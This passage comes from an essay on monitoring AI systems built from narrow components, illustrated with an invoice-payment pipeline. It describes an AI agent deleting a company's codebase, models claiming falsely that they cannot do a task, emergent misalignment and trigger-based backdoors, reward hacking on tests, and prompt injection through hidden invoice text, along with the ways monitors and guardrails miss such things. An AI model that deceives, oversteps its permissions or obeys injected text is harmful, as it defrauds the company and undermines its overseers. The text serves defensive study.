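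The monitors could not distinguish the runs with errors from the clean ones. The extraction stage treated every document as an invoice, even if it was a bank statement, and the comparison stage never received any other type of document to compare. One monitor raised roughly 46 alarms per run about the extraction, and this number hardly changed between runs. The extraction stage had a narrow task and extremely stable behaviour, but it did the task wrongly every time, and the errors in the documents did not visibly change what it did.

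The study by Boston and colleagues shows that low variation helps only if the component responds to what the monitor is supposed to detect. Developers would need to plant known errors and check that the scores change, because the absence of an alarm might mean either that nothing is wrong or that the component isn't responding to its input. The study doesn't show that narrow baselines fail in general, since it covered one unfinished system and did not compare it with a general-purpose agent. Boston and colleagues expect that faults which occur only under some conditions would hide fewer errors.

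Boston and colleagues also give a reason to distrust average accuracy when a system does several types of job. An audit agent with a mean accuracy of 87% might handle routine cases reliably but fail unpredictably on complicated ones, where mistakes do the most harm. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of job would reveal this, whether one agent or several did the work.

### When the baseline goes out of date

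A narrow baseline is sensitive to small changes, including harmless ones. Suppose an update to the invoice system adds one database query to every job, and the monitors keep their old thresholds. The one-task monitor's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, while the pooled monitor's rises only to about 0.3%. If the update removes a query instead, the one-task monitor's thresholds become too loose, and its detection rate falls from 82% to 46%. This gradual or sudden movement of normal behaviour away from the baseline is called drift.

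New inputs can have the same effect even when the component hasn't changed. The company might take on a supplier that sends one invoice for 300 deliveries, or start buying from a country with different tax rules. An operator usually knows when an update happens, but a new kind of input may arrive unannounced, and the first sign may be a run of false alarms.

The Unix research shows that a program's normal behaviour can differ between sites. Hofmeyr and colleagues compared baselines for the same printing program on the same operating system at MIT and the University of New Mexico. Only 141 sequences appeared in both, which was 29% of the MIT baseline and 40% of the New Mexico one. Both baselines still detected the printing attack almost identically, so the differences mattered more for false alarms than for detection. If a developer ships a component with a ready-made baseline, customers will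 probably still need their own.

Those programs at least ran the same code from day to day. An AI component can change its behaviour when its developer updates the model, edits the instructions or connects a new tool. The 1996 method did not account for changes in normal behaviour over time. By 2008, Forrest and colleagues had listed the need to relearn normal behaviour after a configuration change as one of the limits of learned baselines.

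Relearning takes data, and a narrow task has less of it. In the earlier example, the monitor knew the average and standard deviation exactly. If it has to estimate them from past runs and still keep false alarms to 0.1%, it needs a higher threshold to allow for its uncertainty:

| Past runs of the task | Approximate detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 100 | 79% |
| Unlimited | 82% |

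A common job would reach 100 runs within a day, but a job that comes up twice a month would take four years. If the company updates the component every few months, the rare job will never have enough runs for a reliable baseline. Pooling that job with similar ones might then work better, even though the pooled scores vary more.

Very small samples can also make a threshold impossible to reach. Boston and colleagues compared documents within the same run, which typically contained about ten, and for some timing measures set the threshold at three standard deviations. In a group of ten, no value can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations above an average that includes it, so that threshold can never trigger an alarm, however slow one of the documents is.

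The developer of a narrow component may be able to list most of the ways in which its normal work varies, as Forrest and colleagues did with their 112 messages, and replay a set of test jobs after each update to get a new baseline within hours. Nobody could write such a list for an agent that accepts any request. The operator can also make false alarms less disruptive while the baseline settles. Forrest and colleagues describe a Linux extension that slowed unusual activity instead of stopping it. An isolated oddity caused a delay too short to notice, while a cluster could hold a program up for hours, which gave administrators time to look.

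Learning the new baseline from live work is riskier, because the work may already include an attack. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule this out for their printing attack, because it needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and nobody at the site printed more than 200 a day. They point out that ruling out an unknown attack is much harder. Collecting the data in an isolated test environment avoids the problem but leaves out some of the odd but legitimate jobs that real users send, which are the most likely to set off false alarms later.

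## Can each component's output be checked against a prediction?

An anomaly detector misses any fault that was there from the start, such as the surcharge that the invoice system wrongly pays on every bill. A prediction check can catch this fault on the first invoice if the expected amount comes from a source other than the faulty policy table, such as the supplier contract. The check also needs no record of past behaviour, so it keeps working when an update changes how a component does its job. But somebody has to find a reliable source for the expected answer.

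### Four sources for the expected answer

A company could check the component that proposes payments in four ways. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Source of the expected answer | Check on a proposed payment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | The amount equals the quantity delivered times the agreed price | A wrong delivery record or a wrong price in the order |
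| Permitted range or format | The amount is above zero and no higher than the order total | Any wrong amount within the range |
| Agreement between independent runs | Three runs of the component propose the same payment | A mistake that all three runs make |
| Learned predictor | A model estimates how likely the payment is to be wrong | Cases that the model misjudges |

Suppose the company ordered 40 chairs at €85 each and only 38 arrived. It owes €3,230, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any other amount. A range check would accept anything up to €3,400. Three runs might all return €3,400 because none used the delivery note, and a learned predictor might not flag that amount either.

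Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues argue in *Specifications* (2024) that developers need to describe both what a task should achieve and how to verify the result. Some tasks supply both descriptions. For example, anyone solving x³ − x = 0 can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. A question about the longest river in the world is just as clear, but a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether "the Mississippi" is right.

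They think both descriptions are easier to write for narrow parts, and give the example of a database in which one part translates a query, another looks for a faster way to run it, and a third carries it out. The part that makes queries faster should never change their results, so a developer can test it by running the same query with and without it. If the database returns a wrong answer, the developer can check each part in turn, then look for the fault inside the one that failed. Their position paper gives a reason to expect better checks, based on cars and conventional software, but doesn't measure them.

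Much of this is possible without splitting up an AI system. The code that calculates €3,230 could just as well check a general-purpose agent's call to the payment system. Splitting the system adds expected answers for intermediate results, such as the number of chairs on the delivery note. These can help the company catch mistakes that leave the final amount unchanged, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order with the same total.

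A fixed format gives only limited help in checking a component's output. Developers can force a language model to fill in a form with the right fields, but Stoica and colleagues point out that such forms mostly govern the output's syntax, not its meaning. For example, a payment record can have every field in place and still name the wrong supplier.

### The letter to the supplier

The component that writes to suppliers has no single right letter to check its output against. Suppose it has to explain that two of the 40 chairs are missing and that the company will pay for the other 38, and it writes a letter apologising for the delay and promising to settle the invoice shortly. The letter is polite and mentions the right invoice, but the supplier may read it as a promise to pay for all 40.

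Thousands of different letters would do this job, so comparing the output with a model answer is of little use. Three runs would produce three different wordings even if all the letters were fine, so a difference in wording would not by itself indicate an error. A second language model could judge whether the letter promises too much, but it might misread the sentence in the same way as the first. Stoica and colleagues give writing an email as an example of an inherently ambiguous task.

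Rules can still check the facts in a letter. Stoica and colleagues mention a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a recent model for $1, which a minimum price would have prevented. They also describe an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline had to honour. The invoice company could require every amount in a letter to match the payment component's figure. It could even restrict the letter-writing component to twelve approved letters. The output would then be easy to check, but the company would lose most of the flexibility it wanted from a language model.

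### Checking where information came from

An operator may know where an output's contents should come from even when nobody can predict what they should be. This knowledge matters most for prompt injection, an attack in which a model is made to treat text inside an email or document as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction in tiny white letters to use a different bank account.

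CaMeL, a design from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), guards against prompt injection by controlling how data moves between steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate paper about using the design in companies, explains that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. The system writes its plan for using tools as a program in a restricted form of Python. It labels each input with its origin and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

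For invoices, the policy might allow a payment only to an account number from the company's own supplier file. If the hidden line leads the model to propose a new account, that number is still labeled as coming from the invoice, so the check blocks the payment. The check doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so it can also stop wordings that nobody has seen before. This requires separate steps with values the system can label. Inside a single model's context, the hidden line and the company's instructions mix, and a monitor can't trace which of them led to the payment.

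The protection covers only where the data came from, so if a clerk has typed the wrong account into the supplier file, the payment still goes through. The protection also depends on the software tracking every value correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to strongly guarantee where information flows, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

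The design also prevents some legitimate tasks from finishing automatically. In the earlier example, 100 invoices a year arrived with a new bank account, and 10 of them were fraudulent. The policy would stop all 100, so a person would have to deal with the 90 honest changes. The burden on a company depends on how often outsiders' data has to determine what the system does next. It would be low for paying regular suppliers and high for an assistant that carries out requests sent by email.

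### Voting on a million small steps

A company can also run a component several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves.

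The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next call.

MAKER first discards answers that have the wrong format or are longer than 750 tokens, since both suggest an error. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model tends to produce longer answers when its reasoning has gone wrong. About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 short answers. MAKER then keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other.

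If p is the chance that a single answer is right and s is the number of steps, the chance of completing the whole task without a mistake is:

chance of success = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s)

The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong answers to a step are the same, so that they vote together. It also makes the optimistic assumption that mistakes are independent. With p = 99%, it gives these results:

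| Lead required (k) | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99% |

A small increase in k therefore makes a large difference. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, with k = 3, and got every move right. Each move needed at least three answers, but few needed many more.

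Voting also works much better on small steps because the answers are easy to compare. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would write a correct list of 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts, so two attempts would almost never agree on a correct list.

A monitor can also use the votes. One move took 18 rounds of voting, from which an operator could infer that something about that step was difficult, even if nobody knew the right answer. Unanimous votes are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the step is easy or that every run makes the same mistake.

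The puzzle was a favourable case. Each step has one correct move under the strategy, which the researchers put in the prompt, so they could measure the error rate beforehand and choose k accordingly. The next call also needs only the position of the disks, so splitting the task avoids the loss of information that can make teams of agents perform worse. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only the execution of a plan, and leave the creation of plans mostly to future work. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the system would still have followed it, despite the voting at each step.

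The right answer is on the page when a component reads an account number from a scanned invoice, but not when it decides how much to pay for 38 chairs with scratched legs. Repeated runs of the same model might agree on a 10% discount simply because they share a model, so their agreement doesn't show that 10% is the right amount.

### When the checkers make the same mistakes

Engineers have relied on agreement between independent programs for decades. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the programs' results differed. This works only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

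Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities work separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

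Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such tests, given each program's failure rate. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the researchers' first analysis involved programs from both.

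Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had studied only one application, and that several versions might still be better than one. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

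Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

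Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good ones could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs shared the same mistake and voting could not remove it.

Language models share mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. So replacing both a component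 and its checker with more accurate models may reduce mistakes overall, but the checker may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Some made-up numbers show the effect on a prediction check. Suppose the invoice reader misreads 2% of amounts, and so does a second model that checks it. In the independent case, assume that they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. In the other case, the checker repeats half of the reader's mistakes. For 10,000 invoices, the results would be:

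| | Independent mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's mistakes caught | 196 | 100 |
| Reader's mistakes missed | 4 | 100 |
| False alarms | 196 | 100 |

A pair of models that share mistakes lets 25 times as many errors through. It also raises half as many false alarms, so an operator who looked only at how often the two models disagree might prefer the worse pair.

More checkers don't solve this problem. If ρ is the average correlation between the checkers' results, the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N checkers are worth only this many independent ones:

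effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten checkers are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. No method that selects one of the models' answers could score higher than that, because every answer to the remaining questions was wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that this limit holds in general.

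It is less clear how much a company gains by using models from different developers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that voting between five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped most. But in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models with different origins agreed on their errors 43.9% of the time, slightly more than the 42.0% for related pairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different brand names are weak evidence of independence, because developers train on overlapping data and often build on the same models. Models from different developers also judge the work against the same specification, which may be wrong.

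A company that uses one model to check another's reading of invoices should test both on its own invoices and count how often they make the same mistake. It may gain more by giving the checker different evidence. If both models read the same smudged invoice, they can make the same mistake. A checker that reads the delivery note instead could still misread it, but the smudge on the invoice wouldn't affect its reading.

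### Smaller pieces for people to check

People can also check outputs, and may find small pieces easier to check. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 30 programmers, who spent a total of 177 hours repairing faulty programs written by GPT-4. Some received the original program, while others received a version that a language model had split into short functions, each with a description of its task, without intentionally changing what the program did.

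| Programmers | Fully repaired: original program | Fully repaired: divided program |
|---|---|---|
| 19 non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| 11 experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts also took 12 minutes to reach a level of quality that had taken them 40 minutes with the original programs. The improvement was large on difficult problems and minimal on easy ones.

How the model divided a program also mattered. Turning every loop and condition into a separate function helped less than divisions based on what had helped earlier programmers. When people had to pick the more helpful of two divisions without doing the repair, they were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing some examples. A designer's sense that a system has sensible parts may therefore be a poor guide to how easily people can check them.

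The study is encouraging, but it tested something easier than monitoring. The programmers knew that every program had a fault, whereas a person who reviews invoices has to stay alert through hundreds of correct ones. Wen and colleagues also didn't test subtle errors that mislead people, which would matter most if a system were trying to hide something. The model divided the programs after GPT-4 had written them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write in separate functions from the start, its share of fully correct programs fell slightly, from 18.3% to 16.7%. A company might do better to let a model work without dividing the task and then divide the result for the reviewer, which doesn't require narrow components.

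The divided programs also helped GPT-4 check its own work. On one set of problems, it was right 42.9% of the time when judging whether its programs were correct, up from 10.2% with undivided programs.

### A predictor that judges proposed actions

For many actions there is no specification, and a person can't review every one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to fill this gap with "Scientist AI", a system that tries to understand the world but has no goals in it. One part produces theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it causes various kinds of harm. A guardrail would then block the action if the risk is too high:

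block the action if P(harm | action, situation) > permitted risk

Suppose the invoice system proposes to pay €9,800 to a new account, and the predictor estimates a 3% chance of fraud. The expected loss is €294, so phoning the supplier is clearly worthwhile. For a €40 payment with the same 3% chance, the expected loss is €1.20, and the company might let the payment through. An anomaly detector would only report that both payments are unusual.

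The predictor has a single task but needs broad knowledge to do it well, much like Drexler's translation system. The agent it checks could be narrow or general. Bengio and colleagues also list narrower knowledge, a smaller scope of action and shorter planning as ways to make agents safer, so they treat the guardrail as compatible with narrow components. But the guardrail would also provide a check on a general-purpose agent without splitting it up.

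A predictor with a goal might skew its estimates to achieve it, so Bengio and colleagues want to keep the predictor from developing goals. They would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. They would also ask some questions about an imaginary world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it couldn't make its own forecasts come true. Its estimates should be uncertain where the data support several theories, and the researchers expect it to become more accurate with more computing power. They argue for a research plan but give no experimental evidence that such a predictor would work.

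An operator can test some of a component's predictions. Among 1,000 payments with an estimated 1% chance of fraud, about ten should turn out to be fraudulent. Nobody can run the same test for a disaster that has never happened, the kind of harm that most concerns Bengio and colleagues. The risk permitted per action also has to be very low if an agent acts often, because small risks add up over many actions, as false alarms do.

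## Do components stay narrow when they are built from general models?

An invoice reader can have a narrow assignment but broad capabilities. If a company builds it from a foundation model, the reader could probably also write software and draft a persuasive letter to a bank, given the right input.

The difference matters when a tripwire hasn't gone off. Suppose the invoice reader has processed 10,000 invoices and produced only records. If it can't do anything else, that history is a good guide to how it will handle a very strange invoice. Otherwise, the history shows only that ordinary invoices didn't lead it to do anything else.

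Developers can narrow a component in four ways, which they can also combine:

| How developers narrow the component | What it can still do | What an off-task alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool permissions | Almost everything the general model can do, except use tools it doesn't have | An attack, an odd input or a misunderstanding has led it away from its task |
| Fine-tuning on one task | Most of what the general model could do, though perhaps less readily | The same, or the training has changed its behaviour outside the task |
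| Removing knowledge, or confining it to removable parts of the network | Everything outside the removed subject, and some work on that subject if an input explains it | The removal failed, later training restored the knowledge, or an input supplied it |
| Training a small model on restricted data | The task, and whatever carries over from it | Unwanted training data, or the wrong model is running |

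The claim that components will lack off-task competence is false for most of those in the first two rows. It is closer to true for those in the other two rows, but still needs qualifying.

### Instructions and permissions

An instruction such as "only read invoices" is easy to add, but it works only if the model obeys it. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways round the safety guardrails of 19 AI products. Developers had worked hard on those guardrails, so a sentence in a company's prompt is unlikely to be harder to get round. Casper and Mindermann add that a model often complies with harmful requests more readily when it works as an agent than as a chatbot.

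Permissions are more dependable because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent without permission to delete files might still have tried, but it would have failed, and the refused request would have given a monitor a clear alarm.

Denying a component a permission closes only the channel that permission covers. The invoice reader may have no access to email, but it can still mislead the next component if its record includes a free-text field for comments. An alert triggered by refused calls would miss this, because the invoice reader never makes a forbidden call.

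### Fine-tuning on one task

If the company also fine-tunes the reader on 20,000 invoices, the reader will make fewer mistakes and return a record almost by default, but it will probably keep its other abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more training on a relevant task can bring a hidden capability back.

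Ordinary fine-tuning also lacks the resource penalty that Drexler relied on to remove unneeded abilities. The model stays the same size and takes the same compute to run whether or not it can still write software, so the training doesn't reward losing that ability.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside its task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code without disclosing that it has a security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, and it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Most of the other models tested showed the effect less often, but the version of the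 paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50%.

The control experiments suggest that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The model that changed may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over bad code. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar result for cheating on software tests. The model did not learn to cheat when the training prompts explicitly requested the cheating.

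A later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), examines why the effect is uneven, with some questions drawing many bad answers and others few. The researchers found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in overlapping directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions, which is consistent with a single internal change affecting both but doesn't prove it. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

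These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that narrow training produces a narrow component. For example, a company might fine-tune its policy checker on old decisions in which staff quietly approved improper expenses. The checker could learn to approve them too, which the company might notice, but it could also become less honest in other ways that nobody thought to test.

A more hopeful reading is that a broad change gives a monitor more chances to notice that something is wrong. Suppose the company asks the component 50 off-task questions after every update, and that each answer is misaligned with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

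chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer = 1 − (1 − p)^50

The test is almost certain to reveal the problem at p = 20%, but has only about a 39% chance of doing so at p = 1%.

The company has to ask the questions, though, because the fixed formats that make a component's output easy to check also hide this symptom. An invoice reader that fills in four fields has no opportunity to say anything about enslaving humans, so a monitor that watches only its normal work would detect nothing. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and these models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. A component like that would pass all 50 questions if none contained the trigger. The off-task test is still worth running because it takes little effort.

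### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

To make sure a component lacks certain knowledge, developers can remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology knowledge that could stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The strict filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents. A milder version passed some of them to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

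On tests where the model had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the excluded subject. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. When the researchers then trained the models on that subject, they remained resistant to learning it for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens.

Methods that suppress knowledge after training, known as machine unlearning, are much less durable. Casper and Mindermann report that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of deliberate retraining, and that filtering did more than ten times better. (Casper helped to write both documents, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first.)

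An ordinary company may have more reason to worry about accidental changes than deliberate ones. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on harmless Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. The filtered models' scores on that subject did not change. A company that relies on unlearning and retrains a component on new invoices every month could restore knowledge it thought was gone.

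Filtering doesn't stop a component from using information in its inputs. The filtered models did well on the forbidden subject when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it complements filtering, but no defence held when the researchers combined retraining with a supplied passage. After an alarm about a filtered subject, operators should therefore check the component's recent inputs before concluding that the filter failed.

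Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or comply with a bad request doesn't depend on such facts. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results on emergent misalignment. Filtering documents by keyword would not remove a component's ability to mislead the person who reads its report.

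### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers can also let a model learn a subject but control where in the network the knowledge ends up. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general method for this. When a network learns from an example, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies that change by a mask, which depends on the example. In its simplest form:

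new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

If the mask is 0, the example doesn't change that weight. When the text concerns virology, developers could set the mask to 1 for a reserved region and 0 everywhere else. The whole network would still process the text, but only the reserved region would learn from it. After training, they would delete the region.

The method has an advantage over filtering when developers can't find all the relevant text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed what a model learned from the word "California" to one position in its internal activity. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position without being routed there, an effect the researchers call absorption. Once a region has learned part of a subject, the network also uses that region for related text, so the network is less likely to learn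 the same things elsewhere.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 virology-related words to the region. Deleting the region damaged the model's performance on everything, so they repaired it with some general training. They then retrained it briefly on virology. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on virology-related text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. Most of the difference remained when they left the 20 words out of the calculation.

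Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that blocks the unwanted updates more strictly. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and confined biology to a small set of weights. After removing the knowledge in several ways, they measured how much retraining the model needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology:

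| Method | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Confining biology to removable weights | 350 |

Confinement was as durable as the stricter filter, and the model could still learn from the medical and chemical articles that the filter would have removed. However, the model needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

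Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge escaped from the reserved weights. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed them. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens:

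leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, every missed document goes into training as usual, so leakage is 100%. Leakage also fell as the models grew, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of a network. An operator can switch each module on or off, so a single training run gives 2^4 = 16 versions of the model. An AI system could then use one model for all its components and give each component only the modules it needs. Training five separately filtered models took five times as much compute as the single run.

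To measure what a model still knows, they compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to do equally well / its full training

A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a lower ratio means more of the subject is missing. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with switchable modules and 0.85 with filtering. So when labels are incomplete, filtering can leave a model with most of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

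Cloud and colleagues also suggest that if a module with a known function stays on, watching it might help detect when a model uses a particular capability. They give the example of a factory-planning AI that has enough economic knowledge to meet its targets by manipulating market prices. If its economics module became very active while it scheduled a repair, an operator would have a reason to investigate. Cloud and colleagues don't test this method, so its false positive rate is unknown.

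Knowledge that a component needs for its work is harder to confine. A payment component can't recognise fraud without some knowledge of how fraud works, so removing that knowledge would make it worse at its job. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap heavily. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Cloud is an author of all three papers on confinement, so tests by an independent group would strengthen the evidence.

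A little evidence suggests that confinement can work for behaviour too. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to move around a grid of 25 squares and reach a diamond while avoiding a ghost. In only some of the rounds, the training software could detect which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could tell which rounds those were. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in those rounds and to head for a nearby ghost in the others. Gradient routing put the two behaviours into separate modules, and the researchers then used the diamond module alone. With labels for 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%. The result concerns behaviour that a monitor would miss, but an agent on a small grid is far simpler than a language model that pays invoices.

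### A small model with restricted training data

A company could avoid general models altogether by training a small model only on the material for its task. This comes closest to the components Drexler had in mind. The filtered models that Roland and colleagues trained for comparison are a rough guide to what happens, although their training data left out only particular subjects.

One test used models with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics. A model that had never seen a story on the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on those stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. Most of what a small model learns from a story about a deadline is grammar, common words and how stories usually go, which it can also learn from stories on other topics.

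Filtering training data therefore reduces a model's off-task ability but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the missing subjects, probably because larger models learn more that is specific to a subject. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so the exact trend is uncertain.

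An invoice model trained only on invoices would probably pick up some arithmetic and business vocabulary, but it would have little chance of writing working software. Software in its output would suggest that the company had installed the wrong model. The narrow training also makes the component less useful. If its training data had no handwritten notes, it might fail to interpret "second copy, already paid" written in the margin, whereas a general model would interpret it correctly.

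The company must also check where its restricted data came from. If it doesn't have enough real invoices, it might ask a general model to write more, along with explanations of how to read them. Anthropic reports that training on harmless-looking reasoning from a misaligned model can make the new model misaligned too. A dataset on a narrow subject can therefore still pass on unwanted behaviour from the model that wrote it.

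### Checking that an ability is missing

A component's description of its own abilities is poor evidence of what it can do. Anthropic found that when its Claude models were given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform, they sometimes responded that they were unable to do it. A monitor that relied on these responses would record a refusal as a missing ability.

Test scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on their four-choice biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could learn this trick without knowing any biology, so they excluded the questions that three other models had answered correctly after seeing only the choices.

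Retraining gives stronger evidence. If an ability returns after a small amount of training, the component probably had it all along. A model that never learned the subject provides a baseline, as in the Wikipedia experiment. A company could test its fine-tuned invoice reader the same way, by teaching programming to both the reader and a model of similar size that was never trained on software. If the reader learns much faster, the company should assume that an unusual input might also bring the ability out.

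Such tests can more easily show that an ability is present than that it is absent, because a better attempt might still succeed where the last one failed. Their results also apply only to the version tested, so the company would need to repeat the tests after each update.

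## Are the internals of narrow components easier to read?

Suppose someone hides a line of white text in an invoice, and an invoice-reading model takes the supplier's bank account number from that line instead of from the letterhead. The output looks ordinary because it has the right format and a plausible account number. But the model found the number in an unusual way, and its internal activity might show this.

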